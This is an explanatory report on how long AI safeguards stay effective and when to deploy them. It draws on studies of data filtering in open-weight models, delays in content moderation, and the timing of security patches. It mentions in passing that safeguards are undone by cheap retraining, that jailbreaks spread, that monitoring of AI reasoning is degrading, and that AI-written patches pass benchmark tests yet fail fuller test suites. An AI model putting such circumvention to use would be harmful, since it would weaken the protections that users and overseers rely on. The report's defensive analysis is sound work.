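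Calendar ageing also affects internal safeguards. Monitoring of models' reasoning is becoming less reliable, and in May 2026 AISI published a report on how human oversight of AI could degrade.

### Filters on training data

Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on filters that check each request, because users can remove them. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They have to do this before training, so a developer that waits until a model is finished can no longer use this safeguard for that model.

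Until recently, the evidence on durability looked encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that language models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the study also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the request, for instance through a search tool.

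*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and several academic groups, tested the method on biological models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They compared how well the models handled viral and other proteins, and measured how much further training on the withheld data the filtered models needed to catch up.

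As intended, the filter lowered performance on viral proteins and hardly changed performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. In predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36 percent as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered models did. For other proteins, they gained 99 percent as much.

Further training then restored nearly all of the lost ability. The computing cost less than $80, even for the largest model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the method as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable.

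The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that undoing the filter in the earlier language-model study would also cost less than $100. Withstanding ten thousand training steps is a lot compared with other safeguards for open models, but that much training is cheap for anyone with the skill and the data. Getting the data may be the harder part. The researchers left out the cost of finding it because most protein sequences are public, but that cost could be much higher in other fields.

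The result calls for some caution because the researchers trained each model only once and used a single model design. They measured ability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The resources needed for recovery also rose steeply with model size, so they might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

For a decision about timing, it is more useful to describe which users this kind of filter stops than how long it lasts. It may offer almost no protection, even on the day of release, against someone with the data, the skill and $80, and the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. But it may work for as long as the model is in use against people who use the model as published. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

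### Making the estimate

The developer should choose a reference class, a set of earlier safeguards similar enough to serve as a guide. AISI's results suggest matching at least the type of harm, the effort put into the defence, and whether users can download the model. A filter against biological misuse on a closed model is a poor guide to how long a fraud filter will last, and a worse guide for a safeguard on an open-weight model. The developer should define failure before it looks at the records, for instance as a month in which the filter prevented less harm than it cost to run and engineers had no affordable fix. It should also record when each filter was ready and when it went live. If filters that sat unused for months lasted as long after launch as the others did, the exposure clock, which starts at launch, probably matters more than the time since the filter was ready.

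A company can estimate how long a safeguard will last by drawing a **survival curve**, which shows the share of safeguards still useful after each length of time. Suppose the company has records of eight comparable filters. Four failed, after 2, 3, 5 and 8 months, and the other four still work after 4, 6, 9 and 12 months. Averaging only the failures gives a life of 4.5 months, which is much too low because it leaves out the filters that have lasted longest.

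The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each filter for as long as the company has observed it. At every failure, the method multiplies the survival estimate so far by the share of filters observed to that age that kept working. Seven of eight filters got past month 2, so the estimate is 87.5 percent. Six of those seven got past month 3, which brings it to 75 percent. One working filter is only four months old, so it isn't counted at month 5. Four of the other five got past that month, which brings the estimate to 60 percent. After month 8, it is 40 percent.

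A constant rate is easier to use in the formulas. The eight filters have been in use for a combined 49 months, with four failures, so λ is 4/49 per month and the expected life is about 12 months, nearly three times the naive average.

The estimate should be a range, because four failures are very little evidence. Assuming a constant failure rate, an 80 percent confidence interval for the expected life is about 6 to 28 months. This interval accounts only for chance. Attackers may well be better now than when the company launched its earlier filters, so the low end should get extra weight.

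The developer should then check whether its decision changes across the range of expected lifetimes. If the hypothetical filter's successor arrives at month 5, the filter is worth −$91,000 with an expected life of six months, $13,000 with 12 months and $87,000 with 28 months, so the company cannot tell from its records whether to install it. If the successor is a year away, the filter is worth installing at any expected lifetime in the range, so the company doesn't need a better estimate.

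The company should set a date to revise its estimate, early enough that the filter will probably still be working. At the low end of the range, where the expected life is six months, the filter has a 78 percent chance of still working at a six-week review. If it is, the company will have seen four failures in 50.5 months of use, and the estimate will rise only slightly, to 12.6 months. If the filter failed just before the review, the estimate will fall to about 10 months. One filter's record should not change the estimate much in either direction.

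The review should happen earlier than planned if someone publishes a universal jailbreak for a similar filter, an open-weight model matches the company's own, or the company's model becomes much more capable. Any of these can suddenly make the old reference class a poor guide, even if the filter has not yet failed.

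## The cost of delay in content moderation

The harm caused by delay is hard to measure for AI misuse, because developers don't see most of it. Social media companies can see far more of what a harmful post does. Every post and share has a time stamp, so researchers can estimate how much of a post's spread is still to come at any moment, and how much a takedown at that moment would prevent.

Content half-life, a common measure, is the time a post takes to collect half of the reactions it will ever get. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) quotes estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter (now X), 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. A day's delay is therefore 60 half-lives on Twitter and about a ninth of one on YouTube.

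These figures vary with the sample and the definition. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, tracked news providers' public Facebook posts. Half of a post's likes, shares and comments came within a median of three hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), and 83.5 percent came within 48 hours.

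### A model of spreading posts

Schneider and Rizoiu treat an online discussion as a self-exciting process, in which each post makes more posts likely for a while. The potential harm of a post, n∗, is the average number of harmful posts it sets off directly. It resembles the reproduction number of a disease and is below 1 in this model, because discussions eventually die out. The new posts set off others, so one harmful post leads on average to 1/(1 − n∗) harmful posts in total, including itself.

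Now suppose moderators remove the post at age Δ. By then it has set off n∗Δ others, which the paper calls the actual harm. If moderators also remove each of those posts at the same age, the total falls to 1/(1 − n∗Δ), and the share of harm they prevent is:

harm reduction = (n∗ − n∗Δ)/(1 − n∗Δ)

If a post would set off 0.8 others and moderators remove it after it has produced three-quarters of them, n∗Δ is 0.6. Removal then cuts the total from 5 posts to 2.5, or by 50 percent. If the post would set off only 0.4 others, removal at the same stage cuts the total from 1.67 to 1.43, or by 14 percent. Late removal is more effective against the more viral post because each copy that moderators prevent would have had many descendants.

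Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022, about 479,000 with the hashtag #climatescam and 279,000 with #americafirst or a close variant. The table's figures come from applying their formulas to the median discussion on each topic. The paper gives the 24-hour results as 29.18 and 13.29 percent.

| Age of each post at removal | Harm reduction, #climatescam (n∗ = 0.75) | Harm reduction, #americafirst (n∗ = 0.44) |
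|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 58% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 6 hours | 37% | 17% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 1 week | 20% | 9% |

After 24 hours, #climatescam posts have triggered 86 percent of their direct follow-on posts, compared with 81 percent for #americafirst. Removing #climatescam posts at that point still reduces harm more than twice as much as removing #americafirst posts, because it breaks longer chains. Moderators can cut harm by a fifth if they remove #americafirst posts within 2.2 hours or #climatescam posts within roughly a week.

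Delay matters even when moderators have more time to reach a given percentage. Waiting 24 hours instead of one allows about 0.74 extra posts for each original #climatescam post, but only 0.17 for #americafirst. Moderators with limited time should still look at the viral posts first, and Schneider and Rizoiu recommend sending human flaggers to posts with n∗ above 0.8.

The model can also be used to compare a weak early measure with a strong late one. Removing every #climatescam post at 24 hours prevents 14 percent of direct offspring. A measure that worked from the first minute and made people 14 percent less likely to respond with another harmful post would reduce the total by the same amount.

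Some of the assumptions are generous to moderators. Schneider and Rizoiu measured how tweets spread but did not observe any removals, so they calculated the effect of removal by assuming that moderators find every harmful copy. If moderators removed only the original #climatescam post at 24 hours and missed its descendants, the reduction would fall from 29 percent to about 10 percent. Schneider and Rizoiu also counted posts without weighting them by harm, and assumed that harmful posts spread like the others on their topic.

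### How long platforms take

Platforms often take much longer than a day to remove content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report moderation decisions to a public database, including when the content was posted and when they acted on it. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected the roughly 510,000 decisions from 2024 in which five platforms had labelled content illegal. They fitted a constant removal rate to each platform's data, the same simplification we make when we assume a filter has a constant obsolescence rate.

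The fitted average delay was about 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. These are probably underestimates, because the platforms had more very long delays than a constant rate would produce.

The YouTube figure is a poor measure of delays for its most dangerous content, because copyright cases make up 92 percent of its records and took 276 days on average, while hate speech took 12. TikTok's averages ranged from one day for child endangerment to 54 days for fraud. The platforms decide for themselves what to call illegal, and the audit leaves out the more than 99 percent of decisions that they report as breaches of their own terms.

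Truong and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effects of removal delays, because experimenting with real illegal content would be unethical. They built a network of about 10,000 accounts from real Twitter follower data. The accounts post messages and reshare what appears in their feeds, and about 1 percent of new messages are illegal. The researchers varied the average delay before removal and compared the results with those from a network without removals.

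When removal took nine hours or less on average, it cut illegal content by 95 to 100 percent. The benefit shrank steadily as the delay grew, and after about 46 days removal made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in circulation. By that standard, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube remove illegal content too late to reduce its prevalence. The study measured the platforms' delays, but the nine-hour and 46-day thresholds come entirely from the simulation, which assumes that illegal messages are as appealing as legal ones and equally easy to detect.

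### What a day's delay costs

The two studies give different estimates for a delay of one day. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, removing illegal content after an average of one day still cuts both views of it and the number of people who see any by about 60 percent. Schneider and Rizoiu's formula gives reductions of 29 and 13 percent.

Part of the gap comes from how the two models treat a one-day delay. In Schneider and Rizoiu's self-exciting model, moderators remove every post at exactly 24 hours. In the simulation, one day is the average delay, so moderators catch about a third of illegal messages within 10 hours, when removal prevents the most exposure. A takedown in the simulation also deletes the message from every feed at once, whereas in the self-exciting model each descendant stays up for its own full day.

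The simulation measures delays in days and applies its removal formula once per step, so each step amounts to one day. With an average delay of nine hours, moderators remove 93 percent of illegal messages in every step, which leads almost directly to the 95 percent cut in illegal content. But on Twitter, a typical post gets half of its reactions in the first 24 minutes. A model with daily steps cannot show what happens in those minutes, so its nine-hour threshold does not establish a safe waiting time on a fast platform.

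Evidence from Facebook is closer to the pessimistic estimate. Edelson and colleagues predicted how much engagement removed posts, most of them spam, would have had if they had stayed up, and estimated that removal prevented only 24 to 30 percent of it. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) made a similar estimate in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* by comparing removed posts with surviving ones from the same page. They warn that their estimate overstates the engagement prevented, because a post may have stayed up for as long as 24 hours after they last saw it. In their later study, Edelson and colleagues checked pages every two or six hours, which reduces this error.

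### Corrections that arrive late

Community Notes, a system on X, adds context to misleading posts and leaves them up. Volunteers write the notes, and a note appears publicly only after raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This requirement protects the quality of the notes but delays their publication.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) covers about 238,000 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. Once a note appeared, it reduced further reposts by 62 percent compared with similar posts with no visible note. The published version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (2026), reports a 61.2 percent reduction.

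Yet the notes reduced total reposts over 36 hours by only 15.3 percent. Half of the reposts came within 5.75 hours, and only 13.5 percent of the helpful notes had appeared by then. The same notes would have cut the total by an estimated 53.1 percent if X had shown them all two hours after posting. If X had waited more than 24 hours to show them all, the reduction would not have been statistically significant.

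Better notes could not have made up for the delay. The notes reduced later reposts by 62 percent but total reposts by only 15.3 percent, which implies that about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the average note appeared. Even a note that stopped every later repost would have prevented about 25 percent of the total at that point. The ordinary notes would have prevented twice that if they had appeared at hour two.

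For posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok about, *Asking Grok* (2026) found a median of 7.5 hours before anyone requested a note, 10 hours before someone wrote one, and 21 hours before a note was rated helpful. Much of the delay therefore seems to come after a note is written.

AI has made writing Community Notes faster. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86 percent. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

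Their paper also contains a useful test of acting early on weak evidence. X offers AI writers several lists of posts that may need a note. The shortest list includes only posts with several explicit requests for a note, and their median age is about 10 hours. The longest list requires only one weaker signal, such as a user asking Grok whether a post is true, and the median age is about three hours. X's own AI writer screens its drafts much more strictly on the longest list, where it submits notes for 12 percent of the posts it drafts for, compared with 28 percent on the shortest. On both lists, about 10.5 percent of the posts it submitted notes for ended up with a helpful one. The writer could therefore start about seven hours earlier without a lower success rate, though it passed over more posts.

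Waiting for better evidence also carries the risk that it may never come. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9 percent of proposed Community Notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Of the unpublished notes that met every requirement of X's main scoring method except a high enough helpfulness score, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among those old enough to follow over the whole rating period, 44 percent received no ratings after the first day from raters whose votes count.

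Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its evidence is stronger than that behind several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule added about 36,000 notes that raters judged as good as those that only X's method published. Notes that both methods published appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier under the proposed rule, so most of its benefit came from notes that would otherwise never have appeared.

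Repeatedly improving a correction can also use up the time in which it is useful. In February 2026 X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then revises after suggestions from volunteers. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) reports that the revisions made the notes more helpful. But these notes took longer to reach a verdict, and only 1.8 percent earned a helpful rating, compared with 9.0 percent of notes by people and 14.1 percent of notes by AI alone. Only 41 percent of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each revision partly restarted the collection of ratings. The comparison may be unfair to the revised notes, since three-quarters of the posts they covered had attracted no other note and may have been harder to correct.

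### Deadlines and wrongful removals

Governments can try to limit delay by setting deadlines. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. France's Avia law also set a 24-hour limit, but the Constitutional Council struck it down in June 2020. Truong and colleagues explain that the council objected because illegality is often not obvious, and the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge.

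A platform that faces a fine for missing a removal deadline, but none for removing a lawful post, will tend to remove too much. It is hard to establish how often this happens. Truong and colleagues cite a count of comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden during two weeks of 2023, of which between 87.5 and 99.7 percent were legal. But some users will have deleted their own comments, and platforms may remove lawful comments that break their rules, so the count does not show that deadlines caused the disappearances.

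The Digital Services Act calls on platforms to act "expeditiously" but sets no fixed number of hours. Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as the EU's limit, so their main result is better read as a scenario than as a test of the law. A legal deadline would also miss much of the problem, because it starts when someone reports the content, and most platforms already say they act within a median of 24 hours after a report. The delays of weeks and months in the audit are counted from posting, so much of that time probably passes before anyone notices the content.

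For doubtful cases, Truong and colleagues suggest reducing a post's visibility while moderators review it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a post is 70 percent likely to be illegal and a proper review takes a day. If the post is illegal, leaving it up for that day does $1,000 of harm. If it is legal, taking it down for the day does $3,000 of harm to its author and readers. The expected loss is $700 if the platform leaves the post up and $900 if it takes the post down.

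Keeping the post out of recommendations, while its author's followers can still find it, might prevent 70 percent of the harm and reduce a legal post's value by only 30 percent. The expected loss is then $480. This interim step is the best option because it reduces harm by a larger percentage than it reduces the value of legal posts. If it halved both, the expected loss would be $800, and leaving the post alone would be better. An interim restriction on an AI system also has to reduce harm by a larger percentage than it reduces the value of legitimate uses.

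Truong and colleagues did not simulate reduced visibility, but the self-exciting model suggests that it could greatly reduce the number of posts. If it halved the rate at which each #climatescam post set off others, starting from the first minute, the total would fall from 4 posts to 1.6. Moderators would have to remove every post within about eight minutes to match that.

### What carries over to AI safeguards

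An AI developer can use the same basic calculation, multiplying a safeguard's effect by the share of the harm still to come when the safeguard starts working. As with repair times, the developer should measure the delay from when the harm begins, not from the first report.

The harm from a post, however, fades, so the first hours of delay do the most damage and after some weeks there is little left to prevent, whereas a way of misusing a chatbot stays open until the company closes it or the criminals find something better. The fraud filter from the first example prevents $600,000 of losses a month. If it kept working until its successor arrived in month six, installing it a month late would lose one-sixth of its benefit. If the harm instead faded like that of a post, with a half-life of one month, the same delay would lose about half.

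Acting late therefore does more good against an open misuse route than against an old post. Even in the last month before the successor arrives, the fraud filter would prevent $600,000 of losses for $500,000 in installation and running costs. A developer cannot conclude from the 46-day threshold that a safeguard is no longer worth deploying. It also cannot assume that the worst is over after the first few weeks, because losses may grow as more criminals learn the method.

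An AI filter is best compared to a platform's whole moderation system, since both face a constant supply of new cases. But acting late can be less effective with a chatbot. A platform that removes a post after an hour still prevents some of its spread, but a company cannot take back dangerous instructions once its chatbot has given them to someone. A filter therefore has to stop the answer before the user reads it. Reviewing conversations the next day can only help with later requests, for example by getting the user banned.

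Some AI harms spread much as posts do. When someone publishes a jailbreak, others copy and adapt it, so a quick fix may prevent most attempts to use it. We can't tell from the moderation studies how quick the fix must be, because a jailbreak may circulate for weeks among people who put effort into using it, whereas most people see a post only once.

Mistakes also last longer in a chatbot filter than in post moderation. A platform that wrongly removes a post silences one author and can restore it on appeal, but a filter that is too strict refuses every similar request until engineers change it. A developer that ships a filter in a hurry therefore needs a quick way to find and correct wrong refusals.

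## The cost of haste in security patching

A security patch is a change to a program that fixes a flaw attackers can use to break in. Installing a patch on the day it comes out may break something else. Waiting lets an administrator learn from problems other people have with the patch, but attackers may use the flaw in the meantime. Companies have faced this choice for decades and have left records of it, so patching offers some of the best evidence on the harm haste can do.

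### Waiting for others to find the faults

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, reduce the choice to a comparison of two expected costs. An administrator should install the patch on the first day when:

fault risk × cost of recovering from a bad patch + labour ≤ breach risk × cost of recovering from a breach

The fault risk is the chance that the patch is bad although nobody has reported a problem yet. It falls as more people install the patch without trouble. The breach risk is the chance that attackers break into the unpatched system. It rises as news of the flaw spreads and criminals share tools that exploit it. Suppose a bad patch costs $20,000 to recover from, a breach costs $100,000, and installation takes almost no labour. The administrator should then install the patch once the fault risk is no more than five times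 the breach risk, for instance when the fault risk is 10 percent and the breach risk is 2 percent.

To estimate how often patches are faulty, Beattie and colleagues went through 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18 percent. The median time until a vendor announced the fault was 17.5 days. The average was 64 days, because a few announcements took much longer, including one that took 500 days. Three of the replacement patches were faulty too.

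The breach risk was harder to estimate because it varies so much between sites. For administrators who can't work it out, Beattie and colleagues recommend patching after either 10 or 30 days, the points at which the number of resolved patch problems stopped rising quickly. This advice is based on how soon vendors fix bad patches and doesn't account for how soon attackers strike. They also acknowledge that with so few patches, the two dates might be an accident of the sample.

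They add in a footnote that the delay would work much less well if everyone adopted it. Somebody has to install a patch early for the others to learn from the experience.

### The best day to patch

Total risk is lowest where the slopes of the two curves balance. The paper states that it is lowest on the day the curves cross, but in general this is wrong. By that day, the breach risk of the earlier days has already passed, and patching can't undo it. The administrator should ask whether waiting one more day would lower the fault risk by more than it adds to the breach risk, weighting each by the harm it would cause.

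Suppose both kinds of recovery cost the same. The fault risk after t days is 0.18e^(−t/25), which starts at the paper's 18 percent and halves about every 17 days. The breach risk is 0.002t, so it rises by 0.2 percentage points a day. The two risks are equal when 0.18e^(−t/25) = 0.002t, near day 29. The fault risk falls as fast as the breach risk rises when 0.0072e^(−t/25) = 0.002, which gives t = 25 × ln 3.6, or about day 32.

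The two answers happen to be close here. The table repeats the calculation for breach risks one-tenth and 10 times as high. Costs are shown as a percentage of the cost of one recovery.

| Breach risk per day | Day the curves cross | Best day to patch | Expected cost at the crossing | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 66 | 90 | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 points | 29 | 32 | 11.5% | 11.4% |
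| 2 points | 7 | 0 | 27.4% | 18.0% |

In the last row, the first day of waiting lowers the fault risk by about 0.7 points but raises the breach risk by 2 points. Each later day is a worse tradeoff, so the administrator should patch at once. Waiting for the curves to cross raises the expected cost by half. The crossing rule is therefore most wrong in an emergency, when it matters most. For a quiet flaw, the rule has the administrator patch more than three weeks too soon, but this adds little to the expected cost.

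The labour term causes a similar error. If installation costs 5 percent as much as a recovery, the crossing moves from day 29 to day 42. But the administrator pays for the labour no matter when the patch goes in, so the best day is still day 32. Labour matters in deciding whether to patch at all and whether to save up patches and install them together.

The exponential curve also somewhat overstates the benefit of waiting. It implies that faults take an average of 25 days to come to light, but the average in the data is 64 days. A month's delay would not have protected anyone from the faults that took half a year to appear.

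### Attacks that come before the patch

Attackers now often exploit a flaw before its patch exists. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, tracks the mean time to exploit, which it counts from the patch's release. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that this was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security, 2026).

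Even when the mean time from patch to first attack is negative, some attacks can come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit seven out of ten flaws 20 days before the patch, and the other three 5, 15 and 50 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, but an administrator who installs each patch within four days still fixes three flaws before attackers exploit them.

The mean is also a poor guide to the typical flaw. Research by FireEye Mandiant suggested that most exploitation in 2018 and 2019 came before the patch or within a few days of it, even though the mean was about two months. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that the mean for 2023 was five days after the patch, although 97 of the 138 exploited flaws were zero-days, which attackers used before a patch was available. The mean did fall from 63 days to minus seven, but the typical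 exploited flaw was already urgent in 2018.

A patch is still useful after an early first attack, because that attack usually hits someone other than the administrator's own organisation. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch came out in July 2025, and three more groups did so afterwards. Several suspected espionage groups began to exploit a flaw in SAP's business software only after the April 2025 patch. Anyone who patched promptly was protected against these later attackers.

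Suppose attacks before the patch's release had already created a 5 percent chance of a break-in, and the daily risk afterwards stays at 0.2 points. The curves now cross at day 18, but the best day to patch is still day 32, because patching sooner can't reduce the 5 percent. The reason to hurry is that a flaw attackers are already using is probably also more dangerous on each later day. If the daily risk reaches 0.72 points in this example, the best day is the day of release.

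A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. If attackers exploited a flaw early, the administrator should install the patch and then search for signs of a break-in. Before the patch exists, the administrator can lower the risk only through measures such as disconnecting the vulnerable service. Beattie and colleagues leave these measures out because they think a service that an organisation can do without probably shouldn't be running anyway. Such measures are more useful to an AI developer, which can often restrict one risky feature and leave the rest of the product running.

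### How long organisations take

Organisations are patching more slowly than they were. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fix such a flaw on all their systems in 2025, up from 32 the year before. They fully fixed 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent, fixed 58 percent on only some machines, and left 16 percent unfixed.

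A company that patches nine machines in ten within a week and the last one on day 43 counts as taking 43 days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports on more than a billion records that Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied to Verizon. These records count each flaw on each machine separately, and their median time to patch was nine days, the same as before. But 35 percent of cases were still open after four weeks, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

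Combining these numbers with Mandiant's doesn't show how long a typical company is exposed. Suzu Labs' *The Remediation Paradox* (2026) subtracts 43 days from minus seven and concludes that defenders have a "buffer" of minus 50 days. But the 43 days is a median and the minus seven is a mean, and they come from different sets of flaws. They also measure different intervals: the minus seven runs from the patch's release to the first attack on anyone, and the 43 days from an organisation's discovery of the flaw to its last repair.

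Most of the delay seems to come from workload rather than the kind of caution Beattie and colleagues had in mind. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11, and the Qualys records grew from 296 million cases to 527 million. Verizon attributes the slowdown mainly to this volume. Even in the best year, at least 60 percent of cases were still open after a week. Abbasi argues that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys sells security software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures suggest that staff capacity is the bottleneck.

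The distinction matters because waiting to install a patch lowers the fault risk only if others are installing it in the meantime and the administrator follows what happens to them. A company that takes 43 days because it is short of staff, and then installs the original patch without checking for reports of trouble, has stayed exposed to attack for longer without lowering its risk of installing a faulty patch.

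Administrators with more patches than time also need to choose which to apply first. Verizon and a research partner examined about 1,000 exploited flaws over six years and found that recent attacks help predict further ones. The chance that attackers return to a flaw within the next 30 days falls by roughly half after a month without attacks, halves again by 90 days, and halves once more by about nine months. A flaw's age is a worse guide. Of the 991 flaws in the catalogue with detectable attacks over the past year, nearly half were under attack almost every day, and four-fifths of that group dated from before 2024.

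Attacks on many flaws never die down, so an administrator who has already waited too long to patch can't assume that the danger has passed. This complicates the breach curve, because Beattie and colleagues expected attacks on a flaw to rise and later fall as attackers lost interest.

### Patches that do damage

In the best-known recent case of haste, CrowdStrike, whose software watches computers for signs of attack, sent out new detection rules on 19 July 2024. The rules supplied 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines expected 20. Machines that loaded the rules crashed, and many crashed again at every restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and the insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

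CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet received it, but computers that could no longer start couldn't download a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the main program, but the detection rules went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike treated them as routine content that it needed to deliver quickly. It has since begun to release such rules in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

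Disasters on this scale are rare, so ordinary faults are a better basis for estimating the risk that a patch is faulty. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes in open-source projects. Nearly 5 percent of the security fixes harmed the software in some way, and 7 percent failed to close the hole completely. An earlier study of large operating systems (Yin and colleagues, 2011), which covered all kinds of bugs and not only security flaws, found that between 15 and 24 percent of fixes for bugs in released versions were wrong.

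The best date depends heavily on which of these figures is used. If the fault risk starts at 5 percent instead of 18 and falls at the same pace, the first day of waiting lowers it by only 0.2 points. That day also adds 0.2 points of breach risk, as in the example above, so waiting has no net benefit and the best day to patch moves from day 32 to day 0. The crossing rule would still give a wait of two weeks.

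If an incomplete fix blocks half the attacks and breaks nothing, the administrator should install it right away and add the other half when it arrives. The danger is that the company marks the flaw as resolved and stops looking for the rest of the fix.

AI systems now write patches too, so patches are produced faster. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

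A patch that passes its tests may still be wrong. In a 2025 study, Wang, Pradel and Liu checked patches that three leading AI tools had written for real software problems and that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. When they ran the developers' full set of tests, 7.8 percent of these patches failed. In 2026 the evaluator METR asked project maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the same benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, partly over style and code quality issues that don't harm users. The changes came from models of 2024 and 2025, and today's models are considerably better.

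Whether to install a faster but less reliable patch depends on the breach risk. Suppose an AI system delivers a patch 10 days before human engineers would. If each day without a patch adds 0.2 percentage points of breach risk, the earlier patch removes 2 points. Assuming a breach and a faulty patch cost the same to recover from, the company should install the AI's patch only if its fault risk is less than 2 points higher than that of the engineers' patch. If the company is already under attack and the breach risk is 2 points a day, it could accept a fault risk up to 20 points higher, so it should be willing to install a patch that it would rightly reject at the lower breach risk.

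### Different priorities, different dates

Two organisations that agree on every probability may still have good reason to patch at different times. *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies* (Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, 2012) uses a model to compare a military organisation with a financial firm. Both want to keep secrets and keep their systems running, and patching protects secrets partly at the expense of uptime.

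In the model, each organisation sets targets for confidentiality (C), availability (A) and security investment (K), and tries to minimise:

loss = ω₁(C − target)² + ω₂(A − target)² + ω₃(K − target)²

The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ express how much missing each target matters to the organisation. The model squares each gap, so a shortfall twice as large counts as four times as bad. For network equipment, the military organisation weights confidentiality at 0.9 and availability at 0.5. The financial firm weights both at 0.5 because its customers expect safe data and working cash machines.

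Patches of varying severity then arrive at random over a simulated year. The organisation installs some on a regular schedule and can pay extra to install one early. Ioannidis and colleagues ran the simulation many times to find the cheapest policy for each organisation. The table gives their results when an unscheduled patch costs three times as much as a scheduled one.

| | Longest wait for a patch on staff computers | Longest wait for a patch on the network |
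|---|---|---|
| Military organisation | 6 days | half a day |
| Financial firm | 10 days | 3.5 days |

Both organisations patch the network faster, because flaws there are rarer but more damaging. The military organisation installs all of its roughly six network patches a year as soon as they arrive. But even the military organisation finds it too expensive to install every patch on staff computers immediately.

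The numbers are illustrative, because Ioannidis and colleagues chose the weights after talking to practitioners and did not measure how real armies or banks behave. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and later work reaches a similar conclusion. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* compares several simple policies, such as patching after a set time or above a set severity, and finds that some are never the best choice and that perhaps no single policy suits every system. A universal rule of 10 or 30 days is therefore unlikely to be right for many organisations.

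An AI developer also has to weigh the harm of blocking users against the harm of letting fraud through, whether or not it writes the weights down. If blocked users complain every day while fraud victims never learn which chatbot wrote the message, the developer will tend to give too much weight to availability and deploy its filter too late. It should decide how to value the two harms before it looks at a particular filter.

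### Staged rollout and rollback

An administrator who delays a patch learns from the thousands of others who install it. The developer of an AI filter usually has nobody to learn from, because it is the only one using that filter. A month on the shelf therefore does nothing to lower the fault risk. (A filter that many companies buy from one supplier is an exception.)

The developer can get the same information from a staged rollout, which starts with a pilot and expands as long as nothing goes wrong. It can also prepare a rollback, a quick way to return to the previous version. The fraud filter from the first example prevents about $20,000 of losses a day. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault that would cost honest users $500,000 a day at full scale, and that the company needs two days to notice the fault and withdraw the filter.

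| Release plan | Expected damage from a fault | Extra fraud losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait three days without testing, then release to everyone | $100,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Release to everyone now | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Release to 5% of users for three days, then to everyone | $5,000 | $57,000 | $62,000 |
| Release to everyone now, with withdrawal in two hours | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

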